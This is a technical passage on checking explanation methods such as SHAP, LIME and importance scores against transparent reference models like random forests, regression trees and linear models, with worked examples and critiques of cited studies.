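To measure permutation importance, the tester shuffles one feature's values among the cases, which breaks its link with the label, and records how far the trained forest's accuracy falls. A third option is to use TreeSHAP, which works from the structure of the trees, to compute the exact Shapley values of the forest's output for every case, and then average their absolute values.

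The three can differ even on a tiny model. For example, the lender approves only applicants with both a steady job and a clean record. Half of all applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have a clean record. The labels match this policy exactly, and a tree for it tests the job first and the record second.

| Score | Steady job | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 1/8 | 1/4 |
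| Permutation importance | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average size of the Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The policy treats the two features identically, and permutation importance and the Shapley values reflect that. Impurity importance gives the record twice the score of the job only because the tree tests it second. Before any split, a quarter of applicants qualify and the impurity is 3/8. Splitting on the job reduces it by 1/8, and splitting on the record removes the remaining 1/4. In a forest where half the trees test each feature first, both scores would average 3/16. But training favours the feature that looks more informative, so if one looks slightly more informative in most samples, it will come first in most of the trees. The gap between the impurity scores will then be larger than the difference in how the forest uses the two features.

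### Importance scores and the training labels

Both impurity and permutation importance depend on the correct answers as well as on the model. For example, a split might divide a group of training cases, 75% of them labelled "approve", into halves with 90% and 60%. The tree votes "approve" in both halves, so in a forest that counts votes the split never changes the prediction. It still lowers the group's impurity from 0.375 to 0.33, which raises the feature's importance score. Permutation importance can instead understate a feature's influence. If shuffling a feature changes many predictions but corrects as many as it makes wrong, accuracy stays the same and the feature scores zero.

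Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, showed that the scores can be biased when features differ in their number of possible values. They simulated 120 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical features, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The label was a coin toss unrelated to any of the features. Over 1,000 runs, a standard forest gave clearly higher impurity importance to the continuous feature and to those with many categories.

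This happens because a feature with more values can be split in more ways. A yes-or-no test can divide two categories in only one way but 20 categories in 524,287 ways, so one of those splits will nearly always happen to fit the training labels well. Permutation importance had no such bias on average and stayed near zero for all five features. However, it varied most from run to run for the feature with 20 categories, so that feature could seem important or harmful by chance in any single forest.

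Strobl and colleagues wanted to find features related to the label, such as genetic markers that predict a disease. By that standard, a high score for a feature that is pure noise is a mistake, but it's not necessarily one in a white-box check. They also counted how often the trees split on each feature, and the features with many categories came up more often there too. The forest used those features, so a correct explanation of its predictions has to include them, just as a correct explanation of the clinic's model has to include the coat.

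Corrected importance scores can therefore make a worse reference. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) removes the advantage of features with many possible split points. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) deals with correlated features, which trees tend to select more often and which ordinary shuffling favours further. It shuffles a feature only among cases that are alike in the features it correlates with. Both corrections help someone studying the disease, but they may mislead someone checking what the forest does, because they may discount features that the forest relies on. Strobl and colleagues' 2007 proposal also changes how the forest is grown, using trees that choose splits without favouring features with many categories, so the forest itself uses its features differently.

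This bias probably affected the comparison with MAME. A yes-or-no column allows only one split, while a numerical column allows many, so impurity importance would tend to rank the numerical columns in Auto MPG and Retention too high. An explainer that described the forest's outputs perfectly would not necessarily do the same.

To find out how much of a disagreement is due to the reference, a tester can rank the features by the average size of their exact Shapley values and correlate that ranking with the impurity importances. If the exact values reach a correlation of only 0.7, an explainer's 0.69 on the same forest is no cause for concern. The tester can also retrain the forest with a different random seed and compare the two sets of importances, since no explainer can be expected to match the reference much more closely than these two sets match each other.

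### When impurity scores are Shapley values

Impurity importance has a closer connection to Shapley values than the lender's tree suggests. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, prove that the two are equal under these conditions:

- All features and the label are categorical, and every split has one branch for each value of the feature.
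- Impurity is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.
- Each tree picks the feature for every split at random and keeps splitting until no features are left.
- There are infinitely many trees and infinitely many training cases.

Trees that choose their features at random test them in every order equally often, and the Shapley value is an average over all orders. Ordinary forests don't test every order equally often, because their splits have two branches and each split uses the best of several candidate features. A stronger feature can then be chosen over a weaker one so often that the weaker one's importance falls to zero, even though it carries information about the label.

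Even when the conditions hold, the result is not a SHAP score, because SHAP defines $v(S)$ as an average output of the model. In Sutera and colleagues' theorem, $v(S)$ is the information that the features in $S$ carry about the label.

The difference is easiest to see in their local version, which gives each prediction its own scores. For an input $x$, it follows the path through each tree and adds up the change in impurity at every node that tests the feature:

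$$\text{Imp}(X_m,x)=\frac1{N_T}\sum_{T}\ \sum_{t}\big(i(t)-i(t_{x})\big).$$

Here $N_T$ is the number of trees, $i(t)$ is the impurity at node $t$, $t$ runs over the nodes on $x$'s path that test $X_m$, and $t_x$ is the node that $x$ reaches next. Averaging these scores over the training cases gives the global importance. Under the conditions above, the scores are also Shapley values, where $v(S)$ is the reduction in uncertainty about the label once the values in $S$ are known.

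For the lender that requires both a steady job and a clean record, the two kinds of score are as follows.

| Applicant has | SHAP: job, record | Local impurity: job, record |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3/8, 3/8 | 0.41, 0.41 |
| Job only | 1/8, −3/8 | −0.09, 0.91 |
| Record only | −3/8, 1/8 | 0.91, −0.09 |
| Neither | −1/8, −1/8 | 0.41, 0.41 |

For the applicant with only a job, SHAP and local impurity scores have opposite signs on both features. The job raises the chance of approval, so its SHAP score is positive. But it makes the outcome less certain, since half of the applicants with a job qualify compared with a quarter of all applicants, so its local impurity score is negative. The missing record lowers the chance of approval to zero, which removes the uncertainty, so its SHAP score is negative and its local impurity score is large and positive. A tester who used local impurity scores as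 the reference for SHAP would conclude that SHAP had the wrong signs for this applicant.

### TreeSHAP as the reference

Exact Shapley values are the best reference for testing a method meant to estimate them in a forest. TreeSHAP can compute them because it doesn't need to try every combination of features. It takes the input and one background case, which supplies the values of hidden features, and checks each leaf. To reach a leaf, a feature must be revealed if only the input passes its tests, and hidden if only the background case does. If both pass, the feature makes no difference, and if neither does, the leaf can't be reached.

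Suppose that $r$ features must be revealed and $h$ must stay hidden. A leaf with output $c$ then adds

$$c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,h!}{(r+h)!}$$

to the score of each feature that must be revealed, and takes $c\,r!\,(h-1)!/(r+h)!$ from each that must stay hidden. The algorithm adds up these amounts over the leaves and averages over background cases and trees. In the lender's tree, for an applicant with both a job and a record, the job's score is 1/2 against a background applicant with neither, 1 against one with only a record, and 0 against the other two kinds. The average is 3/8, the same as from the full formula.

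The tester can then run KernelSHAP, or any other method that estimates Shapley values from inputs and outputs, on the forest and compare its scores with the exact ones. Unlike the comparison with importances, this test checks the sign and size of the scores in each case. It also works for a forest of any size, since nobody has to read the trees. The tester does have to match a few details, because otherwise a perfect estimate will appear to contain errors.

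The reference must be computed for the same output that the method explains. Consider the forest with three trees, each with one vote, and an applicant who lacks only a steady job. If applicants have each feature half the time, independently, the Shapley values for the share of votes are 1/6 for collateral, 1/6 for the record and −1/6 for the job. For the final yes-or-no decision, they are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. TreeSHAP explains the share of votes, or the average probability, because that is a simple average over trees. A method that uses only the final decisions needs a different reference.

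TreeSHAP also has two ways of treating hidden features. The version above takes their values from background cases. The path-dependent version needs no background data. At a test on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. The two versions agree when features are independent, but can differ otherwise. Suppose that half of all applicants have a steady job, and that 90% of those with a job and 10% of those without have a clean record. For an applicant with both, the background version gives 0.275 to each feature. The path-dependent version gives 0.475 to the job and 0.075 to the record, again because the tree tests the job first. KernelSHAP with ordinary background data estimates the equal scores, so the path-dependent version would be the wrong reference for it.

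Comparing outputs wouldn't reveal which version of SHAP was in use. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into predictors by smoothing each feature's scores into a curve and fitting a combination of the curves to the black box. On random forests, the predictor built from the background version of SHAP had an $R^2$ of 0.857 (1 would be perfect agreement with the forest's outputs), and the one built from the path-dependent version had 0.859. Across four types of model, SHAP averaged 0.823, but a control that smoothed the model's own predictions without using any explanation reached 0.781, so most of the agreement didn't depend on an explanation.

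### Scores that follow the paths

Shapley values describe the forest's outputs. For an account of what happened inside the trees, a tester can follow the input down each path and record how the prediction changes at every step. Collaris and colleagues used a method of this kind, by Palczewska and co-authors, for Achmea's model. At each test, the feature receives the change in the share of fraud cases between the node and the branch that the input takes:

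$$\text{score of } f=\frac1{N_T}\sum_T\ \sum_{\text{tests of } f}\big(\bar y_{\text{after}}-\bar y_{\text{before}}\big).$$

The scores are signed and specific to one prediction, and their sum plus the average starting share equals the forest's output. In a forest for the lender's job-and-record policy, they exactly match the SHAP scores if half the trees test the job first and half test the record first. If 80% of the trees test the job first, an applicant with both gets 0.30 for the job and 0.45 for the record, although the forest's output still depends on the two in the same way.

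As with a single path, whether that is an error depends on the question, because the scores accurately record the steps the forest took but also depend on the order of the tests. They are a fair reference for a method that uses the trees' structure, but not for one like LIME, which has no access to that order.

At Achmea, three explanation methods highlighted different features. One used path-based scores, one varied each feature separately to see how much the prediction moved, and one extracted rules from the paths. Varying a single feature often barely changed the prediction, because the model relied on many features in combination. Collaris and colleagues think all three explanations may be valid. The company's fraud experts and data scientists didn't notice the conflict and trusted whichever explanation they saw, even when prompted to doubt it, so their approval could not have shown which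 explanation was faithful to the model.

New scores of this type continue to appear without a comparison against known reasoning. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, add up the impurity of every node on the input's paths, with separate totals for trees that agree with the forest's decision and trees that don't. They combine the totals as

$$e=(p_{\text{other}}+0.01)\,e_{\text{agree}}-p_{\text{chosen}}\,e_{\text{disagree}},$$

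where $p_{\text{chosen}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the forest's probabilities for the two classes. They judge the result by its robustness, meaning how similar the explanations of similar inputs are. A method can pass that test and still be wrong, since one that named income for every applicant would be perfectly robust.

A small example suggests that the formula should be checked more closely. Suppose 20 of 25 trees agree with the decision, the probabilities are 80% and 20%, and every tree tests income first, at a node with impurity 0.5. Income's totals from these nodes are then 10 and 2.5, and its score is 0.21 × 10 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.1. A feature that only the 20 agreeing trees test, at nodes with the same impurity, scores 2.1. Income could therefore be the most influential feature in the forest and still rank near the bottom. Vascotto and colleagues note that choosing between conflicting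 explanations is virtually impossible without a ground truth. For forests of 25 trees, the size they used, exact Shapley values would at least provide a reference for how much each feature moves the output.

### Logical reasons for a forest's decision

A tester can also ask which feature values guarantee the forest's decision, as with the sufficient reasons of a single tree. Starting from one path no longer works, because the guarantee depends on all the trees together. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest*, hand the problem to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Their method has four steps:

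1. Write each path as a list of conditions with the value of its leaf, each tree as a choice between its paths, and the forest as the average of its trees.
2. Add the input's value for every feature.
3. Add the false statement that the forest's decision is different from the one it made. The conditions now contradict each other.
4. Ask the solver for a smallest set of feature values that still produces the contradiction.

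The features in that set are a sufficient reason, because no input that shares their values can get a different decision. For the three-tree lender, fixing collateral and the clean record makes a refusal impossible, so the steady job is not part of the reason. Z3, the solver used here, doesn't guarantee by default that the set is as small as it can be, so the tester should try removing each feature in turn.

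The computation is slow but often manageable. On an ordinary laptop processor, the average time per explanation ranged from 0.53 seconds for a dataset with nine features to 70 seconds for digit images with 784 pixels. A loan dataset with 30 features took 16 seconds per case, or about four and a half hours for 1,000 cases. The time also depends on the size of the forest, and the number of ways to combine leaves from different trees grows very quickly with that size, so these figures don't apply to a model like Achmea's.

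Ma and colleagues compute only one reason per input, so an explanation that gives a different one would score badly against it. It would be better to fix only the features named in the explanation and use the solver to check whether the decision could still change. This takes one query, and any sufficient set, meaning one that guarantees the decision, passes. The tester should first check how many features a sufficient set needs. On the loan data the average was 12 of 30, so an explainer limited to ten features would often fail even with the best choice of features. On the digits, the average was 105 pixels.

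A tester can use a logical reason to confirm that a list of features is enough to determine the forest's decision. The reason does not rank those features or show how much each one contributed, so the tester still needs the exact Shapley values to check the scores attached to the list.

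## Scoring the match and tracing a mismatch

An explanation seldom matches its reference exactly, so the tester needs a measure of how close the two are. Dembinsky and colleagues found no standard protocol for evaluating explanations. Among the white-box checks that DFKI lists, some use a general similarity score, some use mean squared error, and others use recall or precision on the features the model relies on. Each measure leaves out some kinds of error, and which method ranks highest can depend on the measure used.

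### What each measure ignores

Suppose a model has five features and the reference scores for one prediction are (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05, 0). An explanation gives (0.30, 0.45, 0.15, 0.10, 0). It ranks the second feature highest, so a reader would be wrong about the main reason for the prediction.

Top-three recall and precision are both 100% despite this error, because the same three features have the largest scores in both lists. Kendall's rank correlation is lower because it depends on the order of the features. The two lists order nine of the ten pairs of features the same way and one pair differently, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

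Cosine similarity asks whether the scores are in the same proportions, and mean squared error asks how far apart they are. With $r$ for the reference, $e$ for the explanation and $p$ features,

$$\cos(r,e)=\frac{\sum_i r_ie_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}=0.91,\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac1p\sum_i(r_i-e_i)^2=0.013.$$

The table compares this explanation with five others for the same prediction. Kendall's coefficient compares the sizes of the scores, ignoring their signs, as most tests do. A dash means that ties make the measure undefined or arbitrary.

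| Explanation | Top-three recall | Kendall | Cosine | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.45, 0.15, 0.10, 0) | 100% | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.013 |
| Reference with the last two scores swapped | 100% | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Reference with every score doubled | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.073 |
| Reference with every sign reversed | 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.292 |
| 0.20 for every feature | – | – | 0.74 | 0.033 |
| Zero for every feature | – | – | – | 0.073 |

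Reversing every sign leaves recall and the ranks perfect, but it turns a cosine of 1 into −1. In a loan case, applicants given such an explanation would read that everything in their favour had counted against them. Kendall's coefficient gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as a swap at the bottom, although the second hardly matters to most readers. Mean squared error is the same for an explanation that doubles every score as for one that gives every feature a score of zero.

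Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, list stricter versions of the top-three measure. One of them, signed rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the right sign and the right position, which gives the first explanation 1/3 and the reversed one 0. But they object that none of these measures takes account of how large the scores are. An explanation that gives the first of two features the larger positive score gets full marks for a model with weights (0.7, 0.3), and also for models with weights (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01). This is a good reason not to rely on ranks and signs alone, but we can still use references, since mean squared error does depend on the size of the scores. For the explanation (0.7, 0.3), it rises from 0 for the first model to 0.08 for the second and 0.27 for the other two.

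Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation because software usually shows users a list sorted by size, and because ranks let them compare methods whose scores are on different scales. They concede that it works less well when many features are unimportant. For example, if 15 of a model's 20 features have tiny weights, and an explanation ranks the five important ones perfectly but orders the rest at random, Kendall's coefficient averages only 0.45.

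The choice of measure changed the winner in the 2021 version of their study. On logistic regression, local permutation importance had the highest average rank correlation, 0.55 against 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP. LIME came first on both cosine and Euclidean similarity. (Two of the paper's tables swap the labels of these two measures, but LIME leads on both either way.)

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) illustrates the same sensitivity with two explanations of a three-feature prediction, but the illustration contains an error. It says that one explanation scores better on Euclidean and cosine similarity, and the other on rank correlation. The Euclidean figures are really distances, so the smaller one is better, and the explanation with the better ranks scores better on all three measures, with a cosine of 0.99 against 0.81.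 A tester can prevent this easy mistake by stating for each measure whether high or low is good.

Rules need a different comparison. Suppose the model refuses applicants with an income below 30,000 and a missed payment, and the explanation gives the rule as "income below 31,000 and a missed payment". If the tester counts matching conditions, only one of the two matches. If the tester counts applicants, the rules may be almost identical: when 100 applicants meet the first rule and 104 meet the second, the overlap is 100/104, or 96%. Counting applicants treats small differences in thresholds more fairly, but it can give a high score to a rule that uses the wrong feature if that feature picks out nearly the same people. The tester can use the two figures together to tell which has happened.

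### Baselines, repetition and results by input

Each measure needs its own random baseline. A cosine of 0.91 should be compared with the 0.74 reached by giving every feature the same score, and with the 0.55 that randomly shuffling the reference's scores gives on average. Kendall's coefficient averages zero for a random order, but with only five features, a random order still reaches 0.8 or more one time in 24.

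A random explainer can also expose a bad measure. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) deleted pixels from photographs and recorded how fast an image classifier got worse. It got worse faster when they deleted pixels at random than when they started with the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a popular highlighting method. They conclude that the deletion test can't be trusted to rank the two, not that random explanations are better than Grad-CAM's.

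The other useful baseline is a constant explainer, which returns the same scores for every input. Its result shows how much the reference varies between inputs. It can get a perfect score when the reference is a linear model's coefficients, which is why Rawal and colleagues, like Rahnama and colleagues, object to that reference.

Testers need to repeat the check on several trained models as well as on many inputs. Suppose a tester explains 1,000 inputs and the match varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% interval for the average is then about ±0.02, but it applies only to that one trained model. If retraining on another split of the data typically moves the average by 0.05, five trained models give an interval of about ±0.06. A difference of 0.03 between two methods would look clear with the first interval but not with the second. Testers can make better use of the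 same data by comparing the methods on the same models and inputs and computing the interval for the difference. They also need to vary the explainer's random seed, since LIME can give different scores each time it explains the same input.

An average score can also differ from the score of every individual input. A mean rank correlation of 0.8 may come from explanations that are all fairly good, or from 90% that are perfect and 10% that are exactly backwards. The second case is more dangerous because a person who receives a backwards explanation gets no warning. Rahnama and colleagues point out that none of the three methods they tested has a criterion for recognising an input it can't explain. The tester should at least report the spread of scores and the share of inputs for which the explanation has the wrong top feature or the wrong sign for that feature. Splitting the results by leaf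 of the tree, or by distance from the decision boundary, often shows where the failures are.

### The blame problem

When an explanation of a black box scores badly, either the explanation or the model may be at fault. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and argues that it affects every common way of testing local explanations except comparison with an interpretable model.

One of his examples is a synthetic dataset of four clusters. According to the reference, one feature is irrelevant to a certain cluster, but the neural network trained on the data used that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbour. A correct explanation of the network would name the feature, and the test would count that as an error.

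Wang and Wang produced the same effect on purpose. They trained a sparse linear model to recognise handwritten digits. The exact contributions of its pixels scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object. They then changed the weight of the top-left pixel for all ten digits so that this pixel always contributed most. Every digit's total rose by the same amount, so the model's answers and its accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. The Pointing Game score fell to 0%, although the explanation was still exact.

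In a white-box check, the model can't be at fault in this way, because the reference records whatever it does, sensible or not. An inaccuracy can still come from the method, its settings, too little sampling, or a reference that measures something else, so Akhavan Rahnama goes too far in concluding that a tester can blame the explanation for any inaccuracy. In the 2021 version of their study, Rahnama and colleagues found that LIME's average rank correlation on logistic regression was 0.50 with standardised features but only 0.15 with features rescaled by their minimum and maximum. That drop may have come from the reference rather than LIME, because rescaling moves the zero point. Akhavan Rahnama does acknowledge that each class of model needs its own reference, which is usually why a reference ends up measuring something else.

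### Separating the four causes

It helps to ask what the method would say if it could sample without limit. Call those scores $t$, the method's target at its current settings, and write $m$ for its actual output. Then

$$m-r=(m-t)+(t-r).$$

More sampling shrinks the first difference and does nothing about the second. A tester can work through the causes in this order:

1. Calculate $t$ directly, if a formula exists, and score it against $r$ with the same code. A perfect score clears the reference and the settings, so the fault is in the sampling or the software.
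2. Raise the sampling budget until the match stops changing. If it settles at a low value, sampling is not the main cause.
3. Change the settings one at a time and see whether the match changes.
4. If no reasonable setting helps, compare what the method claims to measure with what the reference measures. If they are the same quantity, the method is wrong. If not, the reference is.

The third step uses the reference to adjust the method, so the published score must still come from the settings fixed beforehand.

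Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of altered copies, so halving it takes four times as many. Running LIME several times each with 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 copies will usually show whether the scores have settled. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's target is zero for any feature the model doesn't use. With a transparent model, the tester knows which features those are, so the scores LIME gives them directly measure its sampling noise. If these scores are as large as those of the features the model does use, LIME needs more copies.

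With few features, the tester can skip sampling. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so an exact SHAP calculation with 100 background cases takes about 100,000 runs of the model, which a small tree can do quickly. A review with twelve different words has 4,096 versions with words deleted, and LIME could use all of them. Twenty features have more than a million subsets. If an exact calculation still doesn't match the target, the likely cause is a bug or a mix-up such as explaining the wrong class.

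### How settings can make a feature disappear

Theory gives the target for LIME on several simple kinds of model. By default, LIME cuts each numerical feature into four ranges with equal shares of the data. Its score for a feature is then the effect of being in the same range as the input rather than any other.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a simplified version of this procedure on linear functions. One function was $10x_1-10x_2$, with eight other features that it ignores. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first two features scores of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the rest zero apart from noise. The features and signs were right, but the sizes were misleading because the two weights are equally large. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's score vanished.

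The reason is that LIME compares averages. Narrowing the kernel moves the centre of the weighted copies from the feature's mean $\mu$ towards the input's value $x$. When that centre falls exactly in the middle of the input's range, the copies inside the range have the same average as those outside it, and the feature seems to have no effect. For a range from $a$ to $b$ and a feature with standard deviation $s$, this happens at the width $\nu$ for which

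$$\nu^2=s^2\,\frac{2x-a-b}{a+b-2\mu},$$

provided the right-hand side is positive. Take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an input of 0.6, which lies in the range from 0 to 0.674. The critical width is 0.88. Above it, a positive weight gets a positive score. Below it the sign reverses, because most of the nearby copies outside the range now lie just above it, so being inside the range looks like having a low value. The weight itself plays no part in the formula, so even the model's most important feature can disappear.

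LIME's default version behaves differently, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows. It weights a copy only by how many of its features fall outside the input's ranges, not by how far away they are. On a linear model, the width then has no effect on the target, which is

$$t_j=w_j\,\big(\text{mean of the input's range}-\text{average of the other ranges' means}\big).$$

But the number of ranges matters. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1. With four ranges, the input's range has a mean of 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the score is 3.33 times the weight. With five ranges, the input falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0, and the others also average 0, so the score is zero for any weight. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this in an experiment with ten features, where the whole explanation disappeared when they went from four ranges to five.

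The width does matter for the default version when the model isn't linear. On a smooth nonlinear model trained on wine data, one feature's score changed sign as the width varied. For text, where LIME deletes words and needs no ranges, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME's targets are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. If LIME matches one of these models poorly, the tester should therefore check the budget and the settings first.

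### When the method or the reference is wrong

The formula for $t_j$ also shows how an explanation can disagree with a reasonable reference even without sampling error. Suppose two features are spread evenly from −10 to 10. The first has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.5, and the second has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 4. Their contributions relative to the mean are 0.5 and 2.4. LIME's targets with four ranges are 3.33 and 2.0, which reverses the order, because LIME treats every value between 0 and 5 alike. This may account for some of the mismatches that Rahnama and colleagues found. They say they changed only the function that the official LIME software explains, so the ranges were presumably switched on, while their reference was the product of weight and value.

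*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces such differences to five choices that a method makes: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, which path leads from one to the other, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity the method passes back through a network. A tester can list the relevant choices for both the method and the reference, and look for the first one that differs. The survey cites an experiment by Krishna and co-authors in which six methods explained the same predictions and the median rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5. Methods that disagree this much can't all match one reference, even if each works as designed.

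Whether a remaining mismatch counts against the method depends on what the method is claimed to show. Suppose a tree has two features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10, and outputs 1 only if both are above 5. For the input (7, −7) the output is 0, and changing the first feature alone can't alter that. LIME's target at its default settings is still 0.23 for the first feature and −0.11 for the second. This is because the input's first feature is in the same range as in the distant corner where the output is 1, and LIME's weights don't account for how far away that corner is. Garreau and von Luxburg call such scores artefacts and say they should be less visible with many features, because inputs then line up with distant regions less often.

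SHAP's exact scores for the same input are 0.09 and −0.16, so it also gives the first feature a positive score. This is correct for SHAP, because a high first feature raises the average output, and a tester who marked it wrong would be using the wrong reference. LIME is supposed to describe the model near the input, where the first feature has no effect, so crediting that feature is an error for LIME. Part of the error comes from the settings. At a width of 0.5, the targets become 0.10 and −0.24, which at least puts the right feature first. But at narrow widths fewer copies have much weight, so LIME needs many more of them before its scores settle.

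## Using a transparent model to test automatic faithfulness scores

People usually judge explanations of black boxes with automatic scores that need no reference explanation, such as the change in output after deleting the highest-ranked features. When an explanation gets a low score, either the explanation or the scoring method may be at fault, and testers can't tell which because they don't know the model's true reasoning. With a transparent model, they can apply the scoring method to an explanation already known to be right. If the method is sound, that explanation should get a perfect score.

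Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four scores this way and concluded that none is reliable enough for real use. They use "fidelity" to mean correctness, not agreement between outputs.

### The four scores

Each score compares the explanation's values $\phi_i$ with the effect on the output of changing some features, usually to a neutral baseline such as black for a pixel. The symbol $\Delta(S)$ denotes the drop in output when the features in the set $S$ change.

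| Score | What it measures | Value the study treats as perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Region Perturbation | The average drop as regions disappear one after another, most important first | 1 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | The correlation between $\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$ and $\Delta(S)$ over many sets $S$ | 1 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | The same correlation, changing one feature or region at a time | 1 |
| Infidelity | The squared gap between the drop the explanation predicts and the actual drop | 0 |

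If $I$ is the amount subtracted from each feature, infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

These scores are still in use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for instance, relies on Faithfulness Estimate and treats a value of 1 as complete agreement with the model.

### The test on regression trees

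The transparent model was a regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a class. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained it on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and explained its predictions for another 2,000. Each image had 128 by 128 pixels, and the tree treated every pixel as a separate feature. The number to predict depended on how many of each shape the image contained:

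$$\tfrac12\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}n_{\text{circles}}\big)+\tfrac14\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}n_{\text{squares}}\big)+\tfrac16\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}n_{\text{crosses}}\big).$$

The target value always lies between −0.92 and 0.92. The trees predicted it poorly, with an average error of about 0.26, but the explanation only has to describe the tree.

To explain a prediction, they followed the image's path through the decision tree and gave every pixel tested on the way an importance weight based on impurity. All other pixels got zero. The result was a few scattered dots, which they took to be a perfect explanation.

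They then repeated the experiment with a second tree and a second dataset, in which the shapes lie on photographs of textures. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the 2,000 images.

| Score | Perfect | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 ± 0.296 | 0.298 ± 0.340 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 ± 0.289 | 0.487 ± 0.353 |
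| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 ± 0.181 | 0.233 ± 0.163 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 ± 23.6 | 86,300,000 |

The best result is 21% short of perfect (the abstract gives 30%). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that all four scores got worse on the textured images, but Region Perturbation improved slightly. Infidelity varied the most, from 0 to 481 on the black backgrounds and from 3 to 48 billion on the textures. The table leaves out Infidelity's standard deviation on the textures because the published figure, 11 billion, is impossible for values with that mean and range. It is probably a misprint for 1.1 billion.

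### Altered inputs

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues mainly blame altered inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. A blacked-out patch blends into a black background but not into a photograph of a texture, which would explain why three of the scores did worse on the second dataset. They also point out that some classifiers have a catch-all class for anything that fits no other class. An example of that class usually stays in it when altered, so the output barely changes, whichever features the explanation names.

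There is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort such scores on image networks. When Wang and Wang masked random pixels within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest, the network's output fell faster than when they masked either Grad-CAM's top pixels in order or random pixels from the whole image. So both the location of the pixels and their scatter mattered, and masking scattered pixels seems to disrupt a network more than masking a solid patch. An explanation can therefore get a better deletion score just because its pixels are far apart.

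It is less clear that this is what went wrong with the trees. A tree uses only the pixels on its decision path, so disturbances elsewhere in the image don't affect its prediction. The two experiments also used different trees, and therefore different explanations, so the background wasn't the only difference between them.

Unfamiliar inputs can't be the main cause of the high infidelity scores. Each leaf of a regression tree predicts an average of training labels, so these trees' outputs can never change by more than 1.83. If the explanation had predicted no change, infidelity could not have exceeded $1.83^2$, or about 3.4. A value of 481 requires at least one predicted drop of about 20. The high scores must therefore come from the explanation's term in the formula, which multiplies the impurity weights by the size of the change in each pixel. Impurity isn't measured in units of output, so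 there was no reason to expect those products to match the actual drops in output.

### Was the explanation perfect?

I think the most serious objection is that the local explanation was itself a choice. The path shows which pixels the tree tested, but the scores also use impurity weights, which don't measure how far a pixel moves the output.

Impurity weights are never negative, but blacking out a pixel can raise a regression tree's output as easily as lower it. Blacking out some pixels on the path also leaves the output unchanged, because the test was redundant or the pixel was already black. Suppose all the pixels on a path have equal weight, but blacking them out one at a time lowers the output by the same amount for six in ten and has no effect for the rest. If thousands of other pixels have zero weight and no effect, Faithfulness Estimate would be about $\sqrt{0.6}=0.77$. That is close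 to the published average, though the match may be a coincidence.

Region Perturbation has a different problem, which is that its best possible value isn't 1 for these trees. An image with an output of 0 can drop by at most 0.92, even with the best possible explanation. Nobody can tell whether 0.22 is good without knowing what the best order of removal would achieve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) leaves such cases out of its analysis, because on a regression model someone first has to decide which direction of change counts in the explanation's favour.

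Even for a linear model, a correct explanation can get a low faithfulness score if the score uses a different baseline from the explanation. In the earlier example, $f=3a-2b+0c$ with the input (1, 3, 9), the products of weight and value are (3, −6, 0), and the contributions relative to the mean are (−3, −4, 0). Both are correct. With a baseline of zero, Faithfulness Estimate is 1 for the products and 0.42 for the contributions. With each feature's average as the baseline, the scores swap.

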